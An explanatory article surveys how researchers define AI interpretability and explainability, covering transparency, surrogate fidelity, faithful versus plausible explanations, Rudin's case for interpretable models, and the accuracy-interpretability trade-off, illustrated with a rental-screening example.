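# What "interpretability" means for AI systems: definitions by accuracy, value, causes and prediction

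## What are the definitions of interpretability trying to define?

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an artificial intelligence (AI) system works, why it gave a particular result, or what it would do in another case. The word spread during the 2010s through machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn their behaviour from data. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) reported that Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 related publications from the previous five years, but they found little consensus among researchers on what interpretability is or how to measure it.

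Authors disagree partly about what "interpretability" describes. Some define it as a property of a program. Others define it as a property of someone's explanation of the program, or of the fit between the program and the people who have to deal with it.

### Two models for one decision

In this field, a model is a rule that turns an input into an output. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) write it as a function f<sub>θ</sub>(x), where x is the input and θ (theta) stands for the parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine how inputs become outputs. Training usually sets these numbers by adjusting them until the model's outputs fit a collection of past cases. After that, they stay fixed while the inputs vary. An input feature is a measured property that the model receives, such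 as a person's income. An explanation is a statement, picture or simpler model offered to a person as an account of what the model did. It is separate from the model and can be wrong about it.

Consider two models that a letting agency might use to screen people who want to rent a flat. Model A uses three features: H, the applicant's years of rental history; M, the number of missed payments; and I, monthly income in thousands. It approves the applicant if

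2H − 3M + 0.5I ≥ 4.

Model A's parameters are 2, −3, 0.5 and the threshold of 4. An applicant with one year of rental history, no missed payments and a monthly income of 3,000 scores 2 − 0 + 1.5 = 3.5, so Model A refuses. Model B uses only the applicant's postcode. It also refuses this applicant, and it agrees with Model A on 95 of 100 past applicants.

The two models are hard to tell apart from their decisions alone, but they leave the applicant in very different positions. Under Model A, an income of 4,000 or another three months of rental history would bring the score to exactly 4, enough for approval. Under Model B, neither change would help, and only a different address could.

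People can follow a rule with four numbers in it without special methods, but large neural networks, the models behind chatbots and image recognition, have millions or billions of parameters in successive layers of simple units. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), a survey of the philosophical literature on interpretability, points out that scientists can know all the parameters of such a network and still not understand it. So many units interact that people can't easily match their activity to features they recognise in the data. Definitions of interpretability differ over what a person would need, in addition to the parameters, to understand the network.

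### Transparency and post hoc explanation

If the agency advertises its system as interpretable, it might mean that the model is simple enough to follow, or that every applicant receives an explanation even though the model is secret or complicated. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) separates these two claims, and this division has shaped much of the later literature. It calls the first transparency, which concerns how the model works, and the second post hoc explanation, which concerns what people can learn from a model after it has been trained.

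Lipton divided transparency into three levels. Simulatability, the level that applies to the whole model, means that a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Models A and B both pass this test. Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thought the ambiguity hardly matters because human capacity is so limited. By this test, no family of models is interpretable by nature. People often call linear models, which add up weighted features, interpretable. Model A is one, but a linear model with ten thousand features would fail the test, and a compact neural network might come closer to passing.

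Decomposability requires each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive meaning. The −3 in Model A has one, since it means that one missed payment cancels a year and a half of rental history. Lipton warned, however, that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk in a linear model can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also receives indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, if the agency added savings to Model A's features and fitted the model again, the 0.5 on income might shrink or change sign, and the original interpretation would no longer hold.

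The remaining level, algorithmic transparency, applies to the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a unique solution. They had no such guarantee for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote. Model A's formula does not provide this kind of transparency, because it does not show whether the agency fitted its numbers to records or made them up.

Lipton remarked that humans have none of these forms of transparency. People explain their decisions post hoc, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. Post hoc methods for explaining models include written justifications, pictures of what a network has learned, similar past cases, and local explanations, which describe how a model behaves on one input and others close to it. Lipton was wary of how easily such explanations satisfy people. He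 described a system in which one model chose actions in a game and another, trained to reproduce what human players had said, produced verbal explanations. These could sound plausible and still misdescribe the first model's decisions.

Many post hoc explanations are surrogate models, which are simpler models fitted to imitate a complicated one. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, objects to calling a surrogate an explanation, because in the philosophy of science an explanation states the causes of something. He prefers to treat surrogates as tools from which people can derive explanatory statements. The rental example supports his caution. Suppose a researcher can see only Model A's decisions and offers Model B as a surrogate. Model B is very easy to understand and matches 95% of those decisions. But an applicant would conclude from it that the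 postcode led to the refusal, which is false, since Model A never receives a postcode.

Later authors often distinguish intrinsic from post hoc interpretability. Gambhir and colleagues call interpretability intrinsic when the designer builds it into the model by constraining its structure, and post hoc when an analyst works on a model that already exists. This division is similar to Lipton's but not identical. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour, usually begins after training, so its timing makes it post hoc. But its aim is to understand how the model works, which Lipton would class as transparency.

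### "Understandable terms to a human"

Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in ...", which covers both halves of Lipton's division. They thought some systems don't need it, such as those that sort letters by postal code, because engineers have studied that problem well and tested the machines in use. They argued that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness, meaning that the people who set the task could not write down everything they wanted. For instance, a lender may want a fair model but have a notion of fairness too abstract to put into the program. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which statisticians can measure and reason about.

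This definition still requires saying what "understandable" means, and Doshi-Velez and Kim conceded that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". They wanted to fill this gap with experiments, and described three kinds.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task. In the rental case, experienced housing officers would review refusals with and without an explanation, and the experimenter would count how many wrongful refusals they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add, as a baseline, how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.

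Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people, but with a simpler task, so that volunteers without special training can take part. In forward simulation, a volunteer receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the volunteer also sees the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different one. For the applicant refused by Model A, "an income of 4,000" is a correct answer. In a weaker test, volunteers pick the better of two explanations, which measures only how good an explanation looks.

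In functionally grounded evaluation, the researcher scores models on a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of features a model uses, without testing people. This costs little, but it is sound only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the stand-in tracks understanding. Counting features would rank Model B, which uses one, above Model A, which uses three. Whether that ranking is meaningful depends on the purpose. An official looking for discrimination would learn something from either model's rule, but would probably worry more about Model B's, even though Model B scored better.

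### Interpretable to whom?

The phrase "to a human" doesn't specify which human. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued that anyone asking whether a system is interpretable should name the person who has to interpret it. They defined explainability as the level to which a system can clarify the cause of its outputs, and transparency as the level to which it provides information about its internal workings and training data. They defined interpretability as how far a given agent takes in and can use that information. On this account, the agency's system has a separate degree of interpretability for each person who has to interpret it.

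Tomsett and colleagues listed six roles that such people can fill. One of their scenarios, a loan application, also fits the rental case with little change.

| Role | In the rental case | What this person may want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | the firm that built the model | how to improve its performance |
| Operator | the agent who types in the application | whether these are the right data to enter |
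| Executor | the manager who sets the policy on refusals | whether relying on the score leads to good decisions |
| Decision-subject | the applicant | why the agency refused, and how to challenge or change that |
| Data-subject | past applicants whose records served for training | how their data affect the outputs, and what deletion would do |
| Examiner | a regulator or ombudsman | whether the system complies with the rules |

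The interests behind these questions can conflict. A lender may fear that applicants who understand the system too well will game it. A letting agency may have the same fear if its applicants learn that declaring another 1,000 of income would change the decision.

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, similarly concluded that there are several types of intelligibility and that the right one depends on a person's goals. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, studied industry practitioners and sorted the people involved into builders, breakers and consumers of models. They also found that interpretability depended on a practitioner's role in the organisation, and that people in different roles negotiated it as a project moved from conception to deployment.

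*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that role-based schemes confuse what people know with what they need. Such schemes assume that a creator needs detail about single cases because creators are usually experts, but an auditor with far less technical knowledge may need the same detail. The schemes also make roles look fixed, although one person can hold several.

Beisbart and Räz give a good reason why interpretability can depend on the audience without being a matter of taste. People care about different questions and weigh simplicity against accuracy differently, but once someone has fixed the question, whether an explanation answers it is a matter of fact. For example, an applicant may not care how the agency chose its parameters, but an experimenter can check whether the applicant can work out from an explanation that an income of 4,000 would have been enough.

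### Interpretability and explainability

Authors who agree on all of this may still use the words differently. Clinciu and Hastie surveyed the literature and found that researchers seemed to use "transparency", "intelligibility", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and that this was causing confusion. Among standards bodies, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates interpretability from explainability on psychological grounds, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes its own definitions.

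Some researchers reserve "interpretability" for models that people can understand directly. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, measures it by how well a given person can understand a model's decision process from the model alone. He uses "explainability" for methods that create explanations to bring out information the model does not show by itself. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) strongly defends the same distinction. It criticizes review papers for failing to separate explaining a black box, a model whose workings people cannot see or cannot follow, from designing a model that needs no such explanation. Leblanc considers interpretability and explainability compatible because, he argues, even a readable model does not show everything a person might want to know. For example, someone reading Model A's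 formula would still have to work out that three more months of rental history would have been enough.

A less strict version of this usage appears in industry. *What is AI interpretability?*, an IBM explainer by McGrath and Jonker, connects interpretability with a model's inner workings and explainability with the reasons given for its outputs, often after the fact.

Gambhir and colleagues, in their review for physicists, distinguish interpretability from explainability differently. For them, interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns its scientific content, or how well people can connect what the model has learned with existing knowledge of the subject. They say Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. By the same reasoning, Model A would be just as interpretable if its −3 became +3. But it would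 then count missed payments in a tenant's favour, which no letting agent could reconcile with what is known about tenants, so it would be interpretable but not explainable. They hold that a model cannot in general be explainable without being interpretable, because people must interpret some part of it before they can relate it to what they already know.

The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, whose 2020 proposal Beisbart and Räz discuss, put the two terms in the opposite order, with explanation first. They hold that explaining a neural network is easy, because one can always describe it as a network of causes, even if the description is too complicated to follow. Interpretation then makes that explanation more understandable by relating it to another one. Beisbart and Räz find this stipulative. They argue that computer scientists work hard at explainability, which suggests that it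 is not trivial, and that computer scientists want to understand a model, since they seldom have a finished explanation to interpret. Beisbart and Räz prefer to treat the two words as synonyms and define both in terms of understanding.

Both "explainability" and "interpretability" have been defined in terms of prediction. TechTarget's trade-press article *How to ensure interpretability in machine learning models* defines explainability as the ability to predict which decisions a model will make from certain types of input. By this definition, a model is explainable to users who know that it mistakes yellow-coated cats for dogs, even if they don't know why. Mittelstadt records almost the same definition for interpretability, that someone who knows the model well should be able to predict reliably what it will do. He also records a different definition, that a person can understand the full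 set of causes of an output.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* defends a distinction between building a readable model and explaining an unreadable one. The distinction is worth keeping because the two tasks fail in different ways. But the words "intrinsic" and "post hoc" already mark it, and using "interpretability" and "explainability" to do so invites misreading, because many authors use that pair to mean something else.

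### What practitioners mean by the words

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked people who work with these methods how they use the terms. Natural language processing is the part of AI that deals with text and speech. The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich, contacted 94 experts. Fourteen expressed interest, and a referral brought the number of interviewees to 15. The researchers interviewed them by video between December 2023 and September 2024. The interviewees worked in nine countries, and each had at least two years of experience. Ten were from industry and five from universities, according to the paper's description of its design and its list of interviewees, but its passage on limitations gives nine and six.

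Seven of the 15 people considered "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeable. Ten said that explainability refers to explaining a model's output, whatever goes on inside, and ten said that interpretability refers to understanding the model itself, including its internals. At least two people must therefore have called the words interchangeable and also given explainability the narrower meaning. The practitioners' definitions were simpler and more consistent than the academics'.

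Eleven of the 15 interviewees said that the explanation methods they used did not suffice for their goals. The most common methods were SHAP and LIME, which work by altering the words of a text and measuring how the model's prediction changes. Several interviewees cited unclear terminology and the lack of agreed standards as obstacles, but the study cannot show how much of the dissatisfaction these caused. Other obstacles included heavy computing requirements and the lack of accepted ways to judge an explanation. Fifteen specialists in language systems cannot represent the whole field, and Dhaini and colleagues warn against reading their percentages that way. The interviews do establish that some people who build and study these systems professionally share the confusion found in the literature.

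### Three purposes

Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine and biomedical data science at Stanford University, sorts the meanings by what people want an explanation for. His scheme appears in *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, 2021). Engineers' explainability explains how a model works, and causal explainability explains why the input yielded the output. Trust-inducing explainability provides the information people need to trust a model and deploy it with confidence.

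One explanation can serve all three purposes. Shah's example is an equation that doctors use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from nine main data points. The calculation uses only multiplication and addition, much like Model A. High blood pressure and high cholesterol cause heart attacks. The result also indicates a treatment, which gives doctors a reason to rely on it.

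In other cases, an explanation serves one purpose but not another. A model that predicted deaths in hospital gave great weight to whether a priest had visited the patient. This fact correctly describes how the model works, but it doesn't tell a doctor why the patient is dying, and it may lead the doctor to stop trusting an accurate model. Shah thinks that would be a mistake, because the useful response to such a prediction is to call the family, and to do that a doctor only needs to know that the model was right nine of the last ten times.

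The word "causal" has two meanings in these examples. Stanford HAI defines the causal kind by the step from the model's input to its output, and in that sense the priest's visit is a cause because it raised the predicted risk. But the examples are about what causes illness in the body, and the visit doesn't cause illness. The same distinction applies to the rental models. Anyone can verify from the formula that low income helped to cause Model A's refusal, but the formula can't show whether low income causes tenants to miss their rent.

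Shah's categories have also changed as others have restated them. McGrath and Jonker describe the trust-inducing kind as presenting the decision process in a way that users find understandable and relatable. A record of nine correct predictions in ten would meet Shah's definition but not theirs, because it reveals nothing about the process. Shah does not think a good record is always enough, however. He says the law should require a causal explanation when automated models deny people loans or housing.

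### Four criteria

Definitions of interpretability use competing labels but draw on four criteria: accuracy, value, causes and prediction. Accuracy is whether a system's outputs are right about the world. For the rental models, that means whether the people they approve go on to pay the rent. Agreement between Models A and B on 95 applicants does not establish accuracy, because both could be wrong about the same people. Value is whether the outputs or explanations help someone do what they need to do, such as contest a refusal or find a fault in the model.

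A system meets the criterion of causes if people can identify what produced an output. Model A refused the applicant because the score fell half a point short, and Model B refused because of a postcode. A system meets the criterion of prediction under change if people can say what it will do when an input or a parameter changes. If the applicant's income rises to 4,000, Model A approves and Model B still refuses. If the agency instead raises Model A's weight on income from 0.5 to 0.75, the applicant scores 4.25 with the original income and gets the flat.

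## Does accuracy make a system interpretable?

A letting agency that has to defend its screening model may quote an accuracy figure. Accuracy can mean how well the model's outputs match what happened in the world, or how well an explanation matches the model. Definitions of interpretability often conflate the two, although a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Accuracy about the world and about the model

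Let f be the model, x an applicant's data and y the right answer, which here is whether the person would pay the rent. Over n applicants, the model's predictive accuracy is

(number of applicants for whom f(x) = y) / n.

Now let g be a surrogate that someone offers as an explanation of f. Its agreement with f, which researchers often call fidelity, is

(number of applicants for whom g(x) = f(x)) / n.

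The second formula does not contain y. Anyone who can run both models can calculate it without finding out how a single tenancy went.

Suppose this time that the agency uses Model B and offers Model A as the explanation. The models agree on 95 of 100 past applicants, so the fidelity is 0.95. Yet the agency would tell an applicant that a short rental history and a modest income led to the refusal, when Model B's decision depended entirely on an address.

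Fidelity is also a poor measure of predictive accuracy. If Model B is right about 80 of the 100 applicants, Model A could be right about 75 to 85, because the two differ on five. Two models that are each right about 80 applicants could agree on as few as 60, if they were never wrong about the same person.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, built a framework on this distinction. They define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. Someone who uses a model to learn what makes tenants reliable can be misled in two ways. The model may have learned the wrong relationships, which is a failure of predictive accuracy, or the interpretation may misdescribe what the model learned, which is a failure of descriptive accuracy. They add a third requirement,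 relevancy, which is roughly usefulness to a particular audience. They also look beyond average accuracy, because a model can be right about most people and much less accurate for one group, and they would not trust interpretations of a model that changes dramatically when trained on slightly less data.

Requiring predictive accuracy makes more sense for a researcher than for an applicant. If Model A's numbers are nonsense, nobody can learn from its formula who pays the rent. But the formula still shows exactly why the agency refused an applicant, and seeing that the numbers are nonsense would help the applicant contest the refusal. People need predictive accuracy to learn about the world from a model, but not to understand the model itself.

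Descriptive accuracy is harder to measure. Fidelity measures only part of it, because fidelity compares outputs. Murdoch and colleagues ask whether an interpretation captures the relationships the model has learned. Model A scores 0.95 as a surrogate for Model B but captures none of the relationships Model B has learned. Murdoch and colleagues complain that researchers often rely on a few hand-picked interpretations that look reasonable. As a partial remedy, they suggest simulation. A researcher writes down a simple process, generates data from it, trains a model until its predictions are nearly perfect, and checks whether the interpretation recovers the original process.

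Choosing a model often involves a trade-off between descriptive and predictive accuracy. People can read the relationships in a simple model directly, so its descriptive accuracy is high, but it may predict less accurately if the data are complex. Training a complicated model and analysing it afterwards keeps the predictive accuracy but risks a less accurate description. Murdoch and colleagues prefer the simple model wherever it predicts reasonably well. One example is a list of seven if-then statements, learned from the records of 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat, that predicts strokes within a year about as well as competing methods.

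### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can also convince people without being accurate about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. NIST's "explanation accuracy" is similar to faithfulness. Low income is a plausible but unfaithful explanation for Model B turning down a tenant. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases such as a judge who sees a plausible but unfaithful explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The judge will then rely on reasoning the model did not use.

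Asking people whether an explanation looks right doesn't test its faithfulness, because people who need the explanation don't already know how the model reasoned. Measuring whether they make better decisions with it doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would trust the answers with better-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

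Fidelity seems more objective, but it depends on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. They find that many existing tests rely on this assumption, and they leave its merits for later discussion. Disagreement does count against a surrogate, because a surrogate that reaches a different decision from the model has misdescribed at least that decision. But the rental case shows that models can make the same predictions using different reasoning. This would be true even if Models A and B had agreed on all 100 applicants, since income and postcode may be correlated in that group. Agreement is therefore only weak evidence in a surrogate's favour.

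They allow that an imperfect explanation can still be useful. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which it goes wrong. They would prefer a graded measure, which could show that a method is faithful enough for one task or range of inputs.

### When a good record is enough

People may not always need an explanation. In medicine, there is a respectable case for relying on validated accuracy, which means accuracy checked against outcomes in cases outside the model's training data. The philosopher Alex John London is a well-known defender of this view. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) place him among those who see no special problem in accurate but opaque systems, because human decision-makers raise similar issues. An experienced radiologist may be unable to explain how she recognised a tumour,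 but colleagues still rely on her record. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for decades before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain.

Erasmus and colleagues point out an oddity in the opposite view. If greater accuracy means less explainability, and less explainability means that nobody can judge whether a system is trustworthy, then people can't assess the most accurate systems, even though accuracy should surely count towards trust.

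If this argument works, it shows that people can sometimes do without interpretability. They still can't tell from a record of correct predictions how the system reached any of them. Whether the record is enough depends on how they intend to use the predictions, as a well-known study of pneumonia shows.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues published a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that a hospital could give priority to those at greatest risk. As Murdoch and colleagues retell it, the data covered 14,199 patients and 46 features, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The model was a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

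score = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ).

Model A is a simple case in which every curve is a straight line. The pneumonia model also had terms for pairs of features, which the researchers could display as heatmaps.

When the researchers inspected the model's terms one by one, they found that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma in these records had all received aggressive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to set priorities would have given patients with asthma lower priority and withheld the treatment that was keeping them alive.

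Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the fault, because asthma patients survived more often in those records too. The asthma term correctly predicted what happens under existing care, but it was wrong about who needs care. Nigam Shah gives the example of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, where the doctor responds by calling the family. The call doesn't alter the predicted outcome, so the model's past accuracy remains good evidence that its predictions are reliable. Using the pneumonia model, by contrast, would have changed the treatment on which its predictions depended.

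A defender of accuracy could argue that the hospital should have tested the decision as well as the forecast, in a trial where the model actually set priorities. Such a trial would probably have revealed the problem, but it would have harmed patients with asthma. The researchers found the problem by reading one term of a formula, but they had to know already that asthma is dangerous. They could easily have missed an equally mistaken term for a feature with no familiar medical meaning.

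A model can also lose accuracy in a new setting. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a neural network for reading chest x-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of machine rather than the state of the lungs. She warns that such a model can become much less accurate when a hospital changes its equipment.

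### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concludes that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She argues that a surrogate must misdescribe its model somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, people could use the surrogate instead. A surrogate with 90% agreement is wrong a tenth of the time, and someone who can't tell which explanations are wrong has no reason to trust any of them.

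This claim is too strong, because anyone with access to both models can run them and compare their outputs. The agency could easily identify the five applicants on whom Models A and B disagree and withhold the explanation from them. But it would not learn from this comparison that the other 95 explanations cite the wrong features.

Rudin argues that a surrogate can imitate a model accurately while relying on different features. For example, a model might use age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a surrogate could imitate the model well with a rule based on race. She believes the news organisation ProPublica mistook such a surrogate for an explanation of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica's journalists fitted a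 linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that it may not, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions", which is sensible, but a summary can still matter to a regulator because a pattern of refusals that follows race may do harm even if race is not an input.

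Jacovi and Goldberg reply to the other half of her advice. They argue that researchers must verify any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable", and that explanations from such models should pass the same tests as post hoc ones. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns weights to the words of a text. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on whether they were faithful to how the models worked. Such tests are needed when designers call a large network interpretable because one part of it is readable, but not for Model A, whose formula is the whole calculation.

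### Do interpretable models have to be less accurate?

Many researchers think simple models predict badly, which would be a drawback of following Rudin's advice. The 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* still states that more explainable models are generally less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. Her claim is mainly about tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as the agency's applications. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in recognising images, but she thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into image-recognition networks without losing accuracy.

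Rudin's best-known evidence is a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On records from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But COMPAS is a weak comparison because, as Rudin notes, experts designed it by hand and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Her work on failures in New York's electrical grid provides a better one. Different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. Being able to understand the results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did.

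She also has a theoretical argument for expecting accurate simple models. Call the lowest error that any available model achieves e, and choose a small tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model with an error of at most e + ε. Because data are finite, this set is often large and its members may work in very different ways. A large and varied set probably contains at least one model that people can understand. The argument makes such a model likely without guaranteeing it, and it doesn't tell anyone how to find it. The algorithm behind the three rules searches for the list that minimises

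share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.01, the algorithm will add a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Such searches are computationally hard, and Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take a lot of effort and expertise to build.

Older comparisons gave her some support. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. More recent studies have tested stronger models of both kinds. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2026), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded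 that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data.

Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that had tried both types of model, on 430 datasets in all. Neither type was consistently better. Neural networks tended to perform better on larger datasets and those with more features, although their lead narrowed over the years. One would expect this advantage because a network can learn complicated interactions among features that an additive model usually leaves out. However, most of the networks were basic, and the search for papers ended in November 2024, so the review provides little evidence about the strongest recent methods.

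Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, did test such methods. They ran 16 models, including linear ones and a modern additive model, on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. The best results came from ensembles, which combine the predictions of many different models in a calculation too large for a person to follow in full. On smaller datasets, the leaders were foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance for use on new tables. Reaching the highest accuracy therefore does seem to require giving up some interpretability. But the main ranking is based on how often one model beats another, as in chess ratings. A model that always lost by a tenth of a percentage point would rank very low, even though it would be just as good for most purposes. Erickson's and Kruschel's teams can therefore both be right, since their dispute depends largely on the size of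 ε.

Some researchers have tried to close the remaining gap by making strong networks more readable. *XNNTab* (2025) describes its neural network for tabular data as fully interpretable. It reports that the network matched black-box models on two datasets and fell behind two rivals on another, though the figures for some rivals come from papers that trained their models differently. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes the last stage of a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. Across 55 datasets, the modified model's accuracy was 82.88%, within 0.2% of an opaque model of the same family.

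In the rental case, this system loses a little accuracy but could show an applicant which earlier tenants had influenced the refusal and how much each one counted. It would not show why the network treated those tenants as similar to the applicant, because the network still computes the similarity from representations that nobody has explained.

Researchers can't measure a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without a measure of interpretability. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the existence of this trade-off contentious and reports that those who dispute it blame much of the confusion on the lack of objective measurement. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites two studies with different results. In 16 classification tasks from pharmaceutical research, opaque ensembles were more accurate, but the loss of accuracy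 from using an interpretable model was limited. A study of policy decisions found no direct trade-off and found that supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. Erasmus and colleagues would add that any trade-off is between accuracy and understanding, not between accuracy and explanation.

Which interpretable method performs best depends heavily on the data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen such methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, some methods were reliably better, and the researchers could use characteristics of the data to predict which would perform best. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, as in approving or refusing tenants, they found no stable ranking and no useful way to predict one. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer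 to train.

Rudin has proposed two ways to regulate black boxes. The stricter proposal, as restated in the 2021 survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, would forbid them in decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. According to the survey, this would rule out black boxes almost entirely, which is plausible because failing to find such a model doesn't prove that none exists. The weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The evidence from tabular data supports at least the weaker proposal. The agency can't know in advance whether an interpretable model would do as well as its current one, but it can fit several and publish the difference in accuracy.

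## Should interpretability be judged by its value to the people who use it?

Knowing how much less accurate an interpretable model would be helps a regulator decide which models the agency may use, but not the refused applicant, who wants to know what to do next. Some authors therefore judge interpretability by what people can do with a system's outputs, or with research on the system. Murdoch and colleagues' relevancy requirement is of this kind, but they also require accuracy. Other authors give usefulness much more weight.

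### Meaning and mechanism

Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes interpretation from explanation. An interpretation relates a model's output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values, so that the user can make a decision. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced the output, regardless of what the output means to the user. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer detected an irregular flow of fuel. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. Most authors use "explanation" more broadly than Broniatowski does.

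One of his longer examples is a refused rental application. The explanation puts the applicant's details into the model's equation and shows that the result is below the threshold, as with Model A's score of 3.5. The interpretation is that the applicant looks risky because of a short rental history, and can address this by building up a longer one. To understand the interpretation, the applicant needs to know why landlords care about rental histories, but doesn't need to know any machine learning.

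Another example is a system that advises doctors on antibiotics for infections of the nose and throat. Like Model A, it adds up weighted features, but it converts the sum into a probability. For one patient, it estimates a 5% to 10% probability of bacterial illness and recommends neither antibiotics nor further tests. The explanation includes only the patient's symptoms (such as fever, cough and swollen tonsils), their weights, and how these produce that probability. The interpretation is that antibiotics have almost no chance of helping, that they could have unpleasant side effects, and that unnecessary prescriptions harm other people by promoting resistance.

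The interpretation is more useful to a busy doctor, but it presents a risk of up to one in ten as almost nothing. Broniatowski accepts that an experienced doctor might still prescribe the drug, perhaps because the patient is especially vulnerable or simply as a precaution. The same probability supports two interpretations, and choosing between them means judging how bad it would be to miss a bacterial infection. Whoever writes the interpretation has already made part of the doctor's decision, so the doctor should be able to see the number as well.

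An interpretation can also be plausible without being faithful. If the agency used Model B, advice to build up a rental history would make sense to the applicant, but following it would not change the outcome.

### Why users differ

Broniatowski bases his distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people remember and use information. According to this theory, people store what they see both in a verbatim form, which keeps the exact details, and as several gists, which keep only a simple meaning, such as "some risk" as opposed to "no risk". They prefer to decide using the least precise form that still makes the distinction they need. People can get the gist without working through the details, so they can grasp an interpretation without grasping the explanation, or the other way round.

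People differ in how much detail they can use and how much they want. People who are good with numbers can understand percentages and fractions that confuse others. Some people trust their intuition, while others like to deliberate, and psychologists have tests for both tendencies. Within their own field, experts rely on gists more than novices do, because they know which details to ignore.

Broniatowski illustrates this with programs that sort online accounts into malicious and harmless. One is right 26.7% of the time and another 52.4%. A novice would prefer the second program. An experienced modeller who knows that half the accounts belong to each class would see that the second is hardly better than tossing a coin, and that reversing all the first program's answers would make it right 73.3% of the time.

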